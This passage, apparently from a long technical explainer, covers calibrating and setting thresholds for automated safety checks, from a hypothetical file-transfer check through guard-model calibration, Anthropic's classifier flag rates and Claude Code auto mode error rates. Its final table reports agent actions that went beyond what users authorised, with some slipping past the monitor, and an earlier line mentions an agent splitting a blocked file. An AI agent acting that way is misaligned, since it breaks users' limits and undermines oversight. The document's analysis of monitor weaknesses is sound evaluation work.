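A transfer that scores 0.65 therefore has roughly a 40% chance of being harmful. Scores just below the threshold are too high by far more, and the highest scores are slightly too low. Of the 1,000 blocks, 600 were correct and 400 were false. The check missed 198 of the 798 harmful transfers, a miss rate of 25%, and its false-block rate was 0.4%.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which means giving harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. These scores rank well. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless transfer, the harmful one is in the higher band about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the ranking. Conversely, a check that gave every transfer a score of 0.008, the base rate, would be calibrated but useless for telling harmful transfers from harmless ones, as Plaud,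 Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*.

### Measuring the gap

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The company takes the gap between the average score and the share harmful in each band, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of transfers:

expected calibration error = Σ (transfers in band / all transfers) × |share harmful − average score|

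The lowest band contributes 0.98 × |0.0012 − 0.05|, or 0.048, and the next contributes 0.01 × |0.08 − 0.54|, or 0.005. The total is 0.054. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from transfers that score below 0.5, which nobody proposes to block. The 46-point gap just below the threshold contributes less than a tenth, even though a small change there would alter a thousand decisions.

A model with low calibration error can still make bad decisions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others.

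The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a harmful transfer and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. T-7731, which the reviewer judged harmless, adds 0.61², or 0.37. If it had been harmful, it would have added 0.39², or 0.15. The month's Brier score is 0.0086 when each transfer is given its band's average score. Giving every transfer the base rate of 0.008 would produce 0.0079. The company's scores are therefore slightly worse as probabilities than the base rate alone, even though they rank transfers well.

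### Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration fixes this by mapping each score to an estimated chance of harm. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) lists logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, and isotonic regression as standard methods.

Logistic scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

chance of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The best fit to the company's bands has a = 10.83 and b = −7.49. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has a lower rate. Suppose the company splits the 0.6 to 0.7 band in two and finds 126 harmful transfers among the 300 in the lower half (42%) and 74 among the 200 in the upper half (37%). Isotonic regression would merge the halves and give both the combined rate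 of 40%. The rates in the five original bands already rise with the score, so isotonic regression doesn't change them.

| Decision score | Observed share harmful | Logistic fit | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.8 or more | 95% | 86% | 95% |

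The isotonic fit lowers the Brier score from 0.0086 to 0.0038 without changing the order of any two bands. The company fitted and tested the map on the same month, so the lower score understates the error on new data, and the company should repeat the test on another month. The logistic curve needs fewer cases, but here it has the wrong shape just below the threshold, where accuracy matters most, and doubles the estimated chance of harm there.

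Rafe and Das recalibrated Jev, a model that answers fixed questions about a text with probabilities. They had it read police reports of road crashes, and people independently judged 2,416 answers. Jev ranked the reports well but overstated how common the events were. Recalibrating on the human judgments cut its calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Jev reports probabilities to only two decimal places, which limits how well anyone can calibrate it for rare events. If the file-transfer check rounded its probabilities that way, the 0.12% for low-scoring transfers would become zero, and forecasts would omit the 118 harmful transfers among them.

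### What the costs imply for the threshold

With a chance of harm p for each transfer, the company can work out where to put the threshold from the costs of its two mistakes. Let c be the cost of a false block and m the cost of a missed harm. Blocking costs (1 − p) × c on average, because the block is a mistake only if the transfer is harmless. Allowing costs p × m. Blocking is cheaper when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

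block when p > c / (c + m)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false block, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This falls between the 8% and 40% bands, so the threshold stays at 0.60. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 5%, so the company should also block the 8% band by lowering the threshold to 0.50. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, so the company should release the 40% band by raising the threshold to 0.70. Adding up the month's errors, weighted by how bad they are, gives the same thresholds.

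| Threshold | False blocks | Missed harms | Total cost at 1 to 9 | At 1 to 19 | At 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,320 | 118 | 2,382 | **3,562** | 1,438 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 198 | **2,182** | 4,162 | 598 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 398 | 3,682 | 7,662 | **498** |

Recalibration errors carry over into this rule. The logistic fit puts the 10% cut-off at a score of 0.49, so a company that relied on it would block about 1,000 more transfers a month, 920 of them harmless, to stop 80 harmful ones. The company would also need narrower bands to find exactly where the chance of harm reaches 10%, because the chance probably rises within each band. A transfer at 0.61, for example, is probably safer than its band's 40% average.

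The rule can also be used to infer the ratio from the company's decisions. The company allows transfers with an 8% chance of harm and blocks those with a 40% chance, so it is treating a missed harm as between 1.5 and 11.5 times as bad as a false block, even if nobody has discussed the ratio. Somebody has to decide how bad a leaked file is compared with a two-day delay, because outcome data can't settle that, and customers, who bear the delays, may disagree with the company. The ratio also varies from case to case, since a file of patient records would do more harm if leaked than a price list. With calibrated probabilities, the company can use a different cut-off for each type of file without recalibrating.

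Hu scores moderators on the same two kinds of error, weighted by how serious each is and how common harmful content is. When no more than 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest (best) score because it raises few false alarms, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. But at 5%, flagging nothing would score even lower by Hu's formula (0.05, against 0.12 for OLMo). Comparisons of this kind should always include having no check as an option.

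### Thresholds set to reach a flag rate

Many operators instead choose a target flag rate and set the threshold to produce it. This requires no outcome data and limits how many people the system inconveniences, but the threshold then rises and falls with the volume of suspicious traffic. Suppose the number of transfers in every band above 0.5 doubles in June, while the harmful share of each band stays the same. To keep flagging 1,000 transfers, the company would need to raise its threshold to 0.70. It would then release 1,000 transfers from the 40% band, 400 of them harmful, even though harm had become more common that month. Under the cost rule, the threshold would stay at 0.60 and the flag rate would double.

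Anthropic sets thresholds by flag rate in its safeguards against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. In its experiments, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mostly sets each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Two of these systems later had flag rates of 0.073% and 0.038% on production traffic. They guarded different models in the experiments, which may partly explain the difference. Still, a threshold that produces a given flag rate on public data may not produce the same rate on other traffic.

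The production system has two stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, scores every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, or log odds, rather than probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues found in earlier experiments that equal weights were close to the best for a similar pair.

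Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The first version of these classifiers reportedly flagged 0.38%, but comparing against it overstates the improvement, because the previous-generation system is listed at 0.073%. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

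Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the proportion of all queries refused. The two rates would match only if every flagged query were harmless. Out of a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 400 of those were harmful, it would wrongly refuse about 0.01% of harmless queries. The flag rate is therefore close to a ceiling on the false-block rate as long as harmful queries are rare, and Anthropic's wording, if anything, overstates how often the system wrongly refuses. As with the file-transfer check, the flag rate does not measure how many harmful queries the system misses.

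### How well guard models are calibrated

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Its score usually comes from the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. These probabilities may not match the actual chance of harm, so applying the cost rule to them directly may set the wrong threshold.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence in its label and how often the label was right. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4 for responses (MD-Judge). Several models assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their answers, far more than their accuracy justified. Liu, Huang and colleagues left out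 commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

Some newer guards do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75 points for its own LLaDA-Guard and finds that two of the most accurate competitors, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, have less reliable confidence scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an error of 4.3 points. A version that reasons before it answers gave 99.8% of cases a score of practically zero or one. Such scores would leave the middle bands of the company's table almost empty, so moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 would change almost no decisions. When the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless cases to be flagged, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

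*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a response can change the safety score a guard gives it, and that training guards to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of each score by a single number T. When T is above 1, every score moves towards 50%. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident and needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 99% becomes about 62%. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of the models' decisions, because the cut-off was 50% and scaling never moves a score across 50%, but it would change decisions at a cut-off of 10%.

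Half of Hu's items are harmful, compared with 0.8% of the company's transfers. If harmful and harmless cases otherwise look the same in both settings, a score that corresponds to a 62% chance of harm on the balanced test corresponds to only about a 1.3% chance on the company's transfers. The company would have to recalibrate on its own cases, however good the published figures were.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

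The cost rule treats the observed harm rates as exact. With a small sample they could be wrong by chance, and a company that picks whichever threshold looks best will tend to pick one that looks better than it is. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that accounts for this. The operator chooses a risk limit α and an error level δ, and the method returns a threshold whose true risk exceeds α with probability at most δ, whatever the quality of the model. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none.

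*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies this to systems that must either allow or block. The risk is the share of allowed cases that are harmful. Suppose the company wants that share to be at most 0.5%, accepts a 10% chance of being wrong, and has reviewers label a random sample of 2,020 transfers. The company tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the strictest. For each one, it calculates the probability of finding so few harmful transfers if the true share were 0.5%, and it stops at the first threshold where that probability is above 10%.

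| Threshold | Allowed in sample | Harmful among them | Probability of so few if the true share were 0.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,980 | 2 | 0.3% | Certified |
| 0.60 | 2,000 | 4 | 3% | Certified |
| 0.70 | 2,010 | 8 | 33% | Stop |

The company can set the threshold at 0.60. In the full month, a threshold of 0.70 would also have met the limit, with harm in 0.4% of allowed transfers, but this sample is too small to establish that. Even if reviewers find no harm, the sample must include at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) allowed transfers, rounded up, which is 460 here.

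Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold, using 47 pairings of a model with a dataset and six risk limits from 5% to 50%. When they took the scores at face value, the risk on test data exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings they could assess. When they chose the threshold that looked best on a labelled sample, the risk exceeded the limit in 52%, though usually by less. With the third method, Learn then Test, it exceeded the limit in 7.8%, but the method returned no threshold in 129 of 282 settings, and without a threshold the system has to block everything. At the 5% limit, Learn then Test returned a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairings.

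When harm is rare, the choice of which risk to limit needs care. In the paper's datasets, 44% to 67% of cases were positive, meaning harmful or, in the document-filtering tests, relevant. In the company's traffic, only 0.8% of allowed transfers would be harmful with the check switched off, so a 5% limit on that share would be met without blocking anything. At the current threshold, the check misses a quarter of all harm, even though only 0.2% of allowed transfers are harmful.

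*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, less strict method, developed for deciding when to accept a language model's answers. For a limit α, it accepts a threshold if the number of errors among accepted cases in the sample is at most one less than α times the number accepted. In the company's sample, 2,010 transfers score below 0.70 and 8 of them are harmful. The method allows at most 0.005 × 2,010 − 1 = 9.05 errors, so it would permit 0.70. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance that this particular sample led to a bad threshold. *LEC* also extends the method to systems that pass uncertain cases to a second model, setting both thresholds together.

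Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the labelled sample. Customers who learn to split their files after a block would break that condition, and the company could not detect the change from any formula.

### When the log holds only "pass" or "block"

Some logs contain no scores, perhaps because the supplier never disclosed them. If the system used a single fixed threshold and the outcomes are known, reviewers could still calculate from such a log that, for example, 60% of blocked transfers and 0.2% of allowed ones were harmful. But they couldn't tell that some blocks had a 40% chance of being right and others 95%, so they couldn't use the log to decide whether a threshold of 0.70 would be better.

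A log that covers several thresholds can also show the harm rate for scores between them. Suppose the company used a threshold of 0.50 in April and 0.60 in May, with similar traffic in both months. The log shows 2,000 blocked transfers in April, 680 of them harmful, and 1,000 in May, 600 of them harmful. The difference is 1,000 transfers, 80 of them harmful, which gives a harm rate of 8% for scores between 0.50 and 0.60. This works only if the log records which threshold applied.

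Plaud and colleagues turn this subtraction into a general method for estimating calibration error when an evaluator can choose one threshold for each case and see only whether the hidden score reaches it. They divide the cases among several thresholds and subtract the results of neighbouring groups. Judging by the rates they derive, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many cases, compared with eight times as many when the scores are visible.

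The Brier score is easier to recover. For each case, the evaluator draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, counts 2t for a false block, 2(1 − t) for a missed harm and nothing for a correct decision, and then averages the results. For T-7731, a draw of 0.30 would produce a false block and add 0.60, while a draw of 0.70 would add nothing. Over many draws the average is about 0.37, or 0.61². The evaluator never needs to see the score, but any single estimate is noisier than one calculated from the score directly.

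Plaud and colleagues also fitted temperatures this way for four language models on two sets of test questions. With one yes-or-no answer per case, they got on average more than 98% of the improvement they would have got with full access to the probabilities. The company shouldn't randomise the threshold it applies to real customers, since a random threshold of 0.05 would block harmless files. But if a supplier hides its scores and lets customers set the threshold, the company could run labelled test files through the service at random thresholds.

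### Why a new version needs new calibration

A calibration map applies to one version's scores on one kind of traffic. Suppose the company upgrades its content model in June, and the new version lowers every decision score above 0.5 by 0.1. The ranking of those transfers doesn't change, but the ones with a 40% chance of harm now score between 0.5 and 0.6, where the old map gives a chance of 8%, and the check allows them. A threshold of 0.60 now has the effect that 0.70 used to have, and the check misses 398 harms a month instead of 198. The flag rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour by customers.

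Real upgrades change scores in less regular ways. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned a small decision model, Kev, on about 10,000 examples. On one dataset, the new version ranked cases much better than the original, but its calibration error tripled, from 0.051 to 0.160. On another, the error fell from 0.225 to 0.024. Hu compared Llama-3.1-8B with a model derived from it by training on another model's reasoning. The original flagged 85% of harmless items and the derivative 17%, and calibration error fell from 0.368 to 0.109. Nobody could have predicted the new relationship between scores and outcomes from the old one in either case. The guarantee from Angelopoulos and colleagues also lapses after an upgrade, because it covers only the model that produced the scores in the labelled sample.

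Calibration can change even when the check stays the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran one guard, Llama-Guard2, on responses from ten language models. Its calibration error was 5.8 points on responses from Qwen and 39.4 on those from Zephyr. So if the company upgrades the agent that prepares customers' files, it should also recheck the scores.

The safest way to upgrade is to run both versions on the same transfers for a month, let the old one decide, and record both scores. The company can then use each outcome for both calibration maps, and doesn't have to keep files beyond their deletion dates to score them again. If it has to switch sooner, it can temporarily set the new threshold to flag 1% of transfers, as before. That keeps the number of blocks steady but doesn't ensure the new version blocks the right transfers. The decision record should name the calibration map as well as the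 model versions. Otherwise an auditor who finds "chance of harm 40%" next to a score of 0.55 can't tell whether the company had recalibrated or made a mistake.

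## Estimating errors when blocked cases have no known outcome

The table of harm rates by score band assumed that the company learns whether every transfer was harmful. In practice, the 1,000 blocked transfers have no known outcome. The company may also learn little about the 99,000 transfers it allowed, because a confidential file can reach the wrong person without anyone noticing. Payment processors learn more about the payments they allow, because cardholders dispute many of the fraudulent ones, though a dispute can take two months to arrive.

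### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the difficulty using bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Anyone who tests a risk model on past cases therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges chose to release, who aren't a random sample.

In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observes it and 0 if nobody does. The data contain only:

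Y = Z × Y*

For the file-transfer check, Y* is 1 if a transfer is harmful. A blocked transfer has Z = 0, so Y is 0 whether the transfer was harmful or not. An analyst who reads that 0 as "harmless" will count all 1,000 blocks as false positives, while one who drops the blocked transfers will have no data for that month on transfers that scored 0.60 or more.

Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case. When people make the decisions, these corrections can fail because the decision-maker knew something the data don't include. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that statisticians can't adjust for a factor nobody recorded. An automatic check may avoid this problem by using only recorded inputs, but it blocks every case above the threshold, so no transfer with a score of 0.65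 has a known outcome that could be given extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

Lakkaraju and colleagues handle the missing outcomes by comparing judges who differ in leniency, a method they call contraction. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and out of every 100 the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. The model picks ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90. Researchers then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear with how many of the strict judge's 80 did, which they can do because everyone in both groups was released. The file-transfer company has only one check, so it has no more lenient one to compare it with, but setting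 the threshold at 0.70 for a month would let it observe what happens with transfers that score between 0.60 and 0.70.

Lenders face this problem when they estimate how the applicants they turned down would have repaid, which they call reject inference. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists studies going back to 1993. A closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

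One approach to reject inference fits a model to the accepted applicants and extrapolates it to the rejected ones. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when the missing outcomes depend on the risk the lender wants to estimate, which is the most important case, the result rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Its author had earlier helped to publish a correction for the 5,780 missing outcomes, but now concludes that the data don't identify what it corrects for.

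Evidence from outside the decision is more useful. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses rejected applicants' credit reports to check whether they repaid other loans. The file-transfer company will rarely have such evidence, though a customer's later dealings with the same recipient might show that the two had an agreement.

### Scores alone can't settle it

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores without outcomes can't even show which of two selection rules is better, so the company may not be able to learn about its errors from the pattern of its 100,000 scores alone. The paper studies systems that rank possible diagnoses for a patient, and it compares two rules for when to accept the top diagnosis. One rule accepts it when its score is high, and the other when its score is far above that of the second diagnosis.

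For the proof, draw two independent random numbers, U and V, between 0 and 1. Let the top score be U and the runner-up's score be U − V, so that the lead is V. Now imagine two worlds with exactly these scores. In one, the first diagnosis is right whenever V is above ½. In the other, it is right whenever U is above ½. The first diagnosis is right half the time in both. Each rule then selects the half of the cases it ranks highest:

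| | Accuracy when selecting by top score | Accuracy when selecting by lead |
|---|---|---|
| World where V decides | 50% | 100% |
| World where U decides | 100% | 50% |

The scores follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no calculation on them can show which rule to use. The same construction applies to the file-transfer check if U is the content score and V is the destination score. If the company had to choose between blocking on content and blocking on destination, its log of scores would look the same whichever choice was right. The proof covers only calculations on unlabelled scores, so the company might still learn more by opening some of the files or letting some blocked transfers through.

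### Reviewing random samples

The company randomly selects 200 of the month's 1,000 blocked transfers and 1,000 of the 99,000 allowed ones. The second sample is five times as large as the monthly sample in the company's retention plan. Reviewers determine from the files what each customer had the right to send.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers in the month | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 1,000 |
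| Harmful among those reviewed | 120 | 2 |
| Estimated harmful in the month | 600 | 198 |
| Estimated harmless in the month | 400 | 98,802 |

The error rates follow:

false-block rate = 400 / (400 + 98,802) = 0.4%

share of blocks that are wrong = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

miss rate = 198 / (600 + 198) = 25%

The same 400 wrong blocks can be 0.4% of legitimate cases and 40% of all blocks, so an operator that publishes only the first figure will make its system seem much more accurate than blocked customers find it. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that Radar, its fraud system, incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 wrong blocks and 1,000 frauds. About half of Radar's blocks would be wrong even if it stopped every fraud, and more than half if it missed some. Stripe doesn't explain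 how it measured the 0.1%.

The estimate of 400 false blocks is fairly reliable, with a 95% interval of roughly 330 to 470. The estimate of 198 missed harms is less reliable because it depends on only two harmful files found in a sample of 1,000. The 95% interval for the rate of harm among allowed transfers is 0.024% to 0.72%. At the lowest rate in that interval, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or more harmful files only 2.5% of the time. At the highest rate, it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates by 99,000 gives a range of 24 to 713 missed harms. If 600 blocks were correct, the check caught between 46% and 96% of all harm. If reviewers read 8,000 allowed files and found 16 harmful ones, that range would narrow to between 65% and 84%.

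In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind on the social network Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions. They judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Among the random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled, so it had caught about 22% of the harmful posts. The 22% is less certain because it depends only on the harmful posts in the random sample. Both figures also depend on how strictly Singh and colleagues read Bluesky's rules. They could retrieve the posts for only about two-thirds of the post labels applied in 2025, so the 83.7% may not hold for the rest.

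EU law gives large platforms a reason to measure both errors. The Digital Services Act requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) that the literal meaning, the share of decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one outcome is much rarer than the other. By that measure, the file-transfer check is 99.4% accurate, but a check that blocked nothing would be 99.2% accurate. They argue that platforms should report the share of blocks that are right and the share of harm caught.

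Sampling by score band makes better use of reviewers' time. Of 1,000 random allowed transfers, only about ten would come from the band between 0.5 and 0.6, which matters most for deciding whether to lower the threshold. If reviewers read 500 files from that band, they would find about 40 harmful ones, a rate of 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. That margin is just narrow enough to place the band below the 10% cut-off that applies when a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false block. To estimate the month's total, the company multiplies each band's rate by the number of transfers in the band and adds the results, so that the heavily sampled band doesn't count too much. In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that sampling by bands of a trained classifier's scores could greatly reduce the labelling needed to estimate the share of harm caught.

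The lowest scores limit how much this can help. Suppose 95,000 transfers score below 0.3, and reviewers read 600 of them and find nothing harmful. If 0.5% of the transfers were harmful, reviewers would get that result about 5% of the time, and the system would have missed about 475 harmful transfers. The company can dismiss that possibility only if it trusts the low scores, which are part of what it is checking.

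Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, estimate errors with as few as ten labels by making a stronger assumption. They assume that the scores of harmful cases follow one standard statistical curve and those of harmless cases another, and they fit both curves to all the scores, labelled or not. With 20 labels, this method gave better estimates than the labels alone on almost all of their datasets. On one dataset, the scores didn't fit the curves and the estimate was biased. Jiang and colleagues' proof still applies, because the extra information comes from the assumed curves and the few labels, not from the unlabelled scores.

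### Letting some blocked cases through

Reviewers can read a blocked file, but they often can't tell from a blocked payment whether the cardholder attempted it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem in patients whose treatment prevented anyone from seeing whether they would have recovered without it. It uses experts' guesses, which it calls imperfect. Operators can avoid guessing by letting a small random share of would-be blocks through and seeing what happens.

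Suppose the company releases each would-be block with a probability of 5%. It releases 50 transfers, and 20 prove harmless. Each released transfer stands for 1/0.05, or 20, would-be blocks, so:

estimated false blocks = sum of 1 / release probability over the released transfers that prove harmless = 20 × 20 = 400

This is called inverse weighting. The margin of error is about 170 either way, partly because the number of releases varies by chance. The company knows it had 1,000 would-be blocks, so it can reduce the margin to about 130 by multiplying that total by the harmless share, 20 out of 50.

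Stripe has used the method on card payments. Manapat, then a manager there, starts with the same 5% release and weight of 20 in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. He then recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises. Payments just above the threshold are the most informative because the model's prediction is least certain there. A payment with the top score is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it loses money and provides little information. For each payment, the system logs the score, the release probability, what it would have done without the experiment and what it did. Stripe can use these records to estimate how any number of new models or thresholds would have performed, without a live test for each.

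The file-transfer company could do the same, and could decide never to release a transfer that scores 0.8 or more:

| Decision score | Would-be blocks | Release probability | Released | Harmless | Weight of each | Estimated false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 500 | 8% | 40 | 24 | 12.5 | 300 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 300 | 1 in 30 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.8 or more | 200 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None | Unknown |

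It again releases 50 transfers, but 23 of them are harmful instead of 30.

Manapat describes two technical problems. If the system releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000. Stripe tracked its error rates over a moving 90-day window, and the rates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. He suggests releasing or blocking all the attempts in a session together. For the file-transfer company, that would mean one random draw for each task, so an agent that splits a blocked file in two doesn't get two more chances of release.

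Deliberately releasing blocked cases is easier to defend for payments because the loss is money, and someone can agree to bear it. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for this purpose. If the file-transfer company released patient records, it would harm patients who never agreed to it, and nobody could undo the harm. The company shouldn't release transfers it believes are probably harmful just to measure its error rate. The same applies to an agent's command to delete a production database, or to anything a fixed rule or a law forbids.

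Having a reviewer read each file before its release would reduce the danger, but most of the evidence would then come from the reviewer's judgement. The review can also distort the estimate. If the reviewer stops 15 harmful files out of the 50 and the company counts only the 35 it released, 57% of those are harmless, so the company will estimate about 570 false blocks instead of 400. The company also learns little from releasing files when harm stays hidden. Cardholders complain about fraud, but a leak of a released file may never be traced back to the company.

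### Best and worst cases

Where the company can neither review nor release blocked transfers, it can still calculate the lowest and highest possible number of false blocks. Between 0 and 200 of the 200 transfers that scored 0.8 or more could be false blocks. Adding the estimated 390 from the lower bands gives a total between 390 and 590, before allowing for sampling error. These limits are called bounds, and narrowing them requires more evidence or an assumption.

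Bounds can be narrow for one error rate and useless for another. If the company had no outcomes for its 1,000 blocks, the share of wrong blocks could be anything from 0% to 100%. But the false-block rate, the share of harmless transfers that were blocked, would be at most about 1%, because so many harmless transfers went through. At the German bank, 4.2% of accepted applicants defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have.

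An assumption can narrow the range. If the bank's rejected applicants were at least as risky as its accepted ones, the lower limit rises from 1.7% to 4.2%. If the chance of harm never falls as the file-transfer score rises, blocked transfers are at least as likely to be harmful as those just below the threshold, 8% of which are harmful. At least 80 of the 1,000 blocks would then be right, leaving at most 920 wrong. Both assumptions are plausible, but the company should state them next to the result. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* also gives bounds when a human decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data, and gives a single figure only under stronger assumptions.

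Bounds also help when reviewers can't decide some cases. Suppose they had judged 105 of the 200 sampled blocks harmful and 65 harmless, and couldn't decide the other 30. Between 32.5% and 47.5% of the sampled blocks would then be wrong, depending on how many of the 30 were harmless. Leaving out the undecided cases would give 38%, which is correct only if the same share of them were harmless.

### Complaints, appeals and reviewers who know the score

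Appeals are an easy way to label blocked cases, since customers choose the cases and explain what went wrong, but the customers who appeal aren't typical. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 customers, 400 of them wrongly, and 10% of the wrongly blocked customers appeal but only 1% of the rightly blocked ones do. The company receives 46 appeals and grants the 40 from wrongly blocked customers. If it counts only the appeals, it estimates that 87% of its blocks were wrong. If it assumes that every block without an appeal was right, it estimates that 4% were wrong. The true figure is 40%, and the company can't work it out from the appeals unless it knows how often each group appeals.

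Complaints about missed harm are similarly biased. A customer's rival who receives a price list by mistake may say nothing, while a patient who finds her records online will complain. The company will therefore hear about the visible leaks, and a check retrained on them may get better at stopping those but not the others.

Reviewers who can see the score may be more likely to agree with it. If a doubtful file is marked "blocked, 0.86", agreeing is easiest. Suppose this leads reviewers to uphold half the false blocks. The company would estimate 200 false blocks a month instead of 400, and its scores would look better calibrated than they are because they had influenced the labels. The company should put blocked and allowed files in one queue, in random order, and hide the score and decision until the reviewer has answered.

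Even unbiased reviewers make mistakes, and these matter most when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless files harmful, they will report about 12 harmful files among the 1,000 allowed ones instead of 2. The estimate of missed harms then rises from 198 to about 1,200 because of these errors. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer should therefore check every allowed file that the first marks as harmful. This adds only about a dozen reviews, but it won't catch harmful files that the first reviewer marked as harmless.

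A second reviewer won't catch a bias that both reviewers share. If both find more harm in Polish files than in English ones, the Polish files may contain more harm, or the reviewers may understand Polish less well. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't separate a real difference between groups from biased labels, and that telling them apart may take a dedicated experiment. The company could have fluent Polish speakers label the same files independently.

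### The error rates published for Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's automatic check, which has two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. The figures are in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

| Test cases | Number | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
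|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
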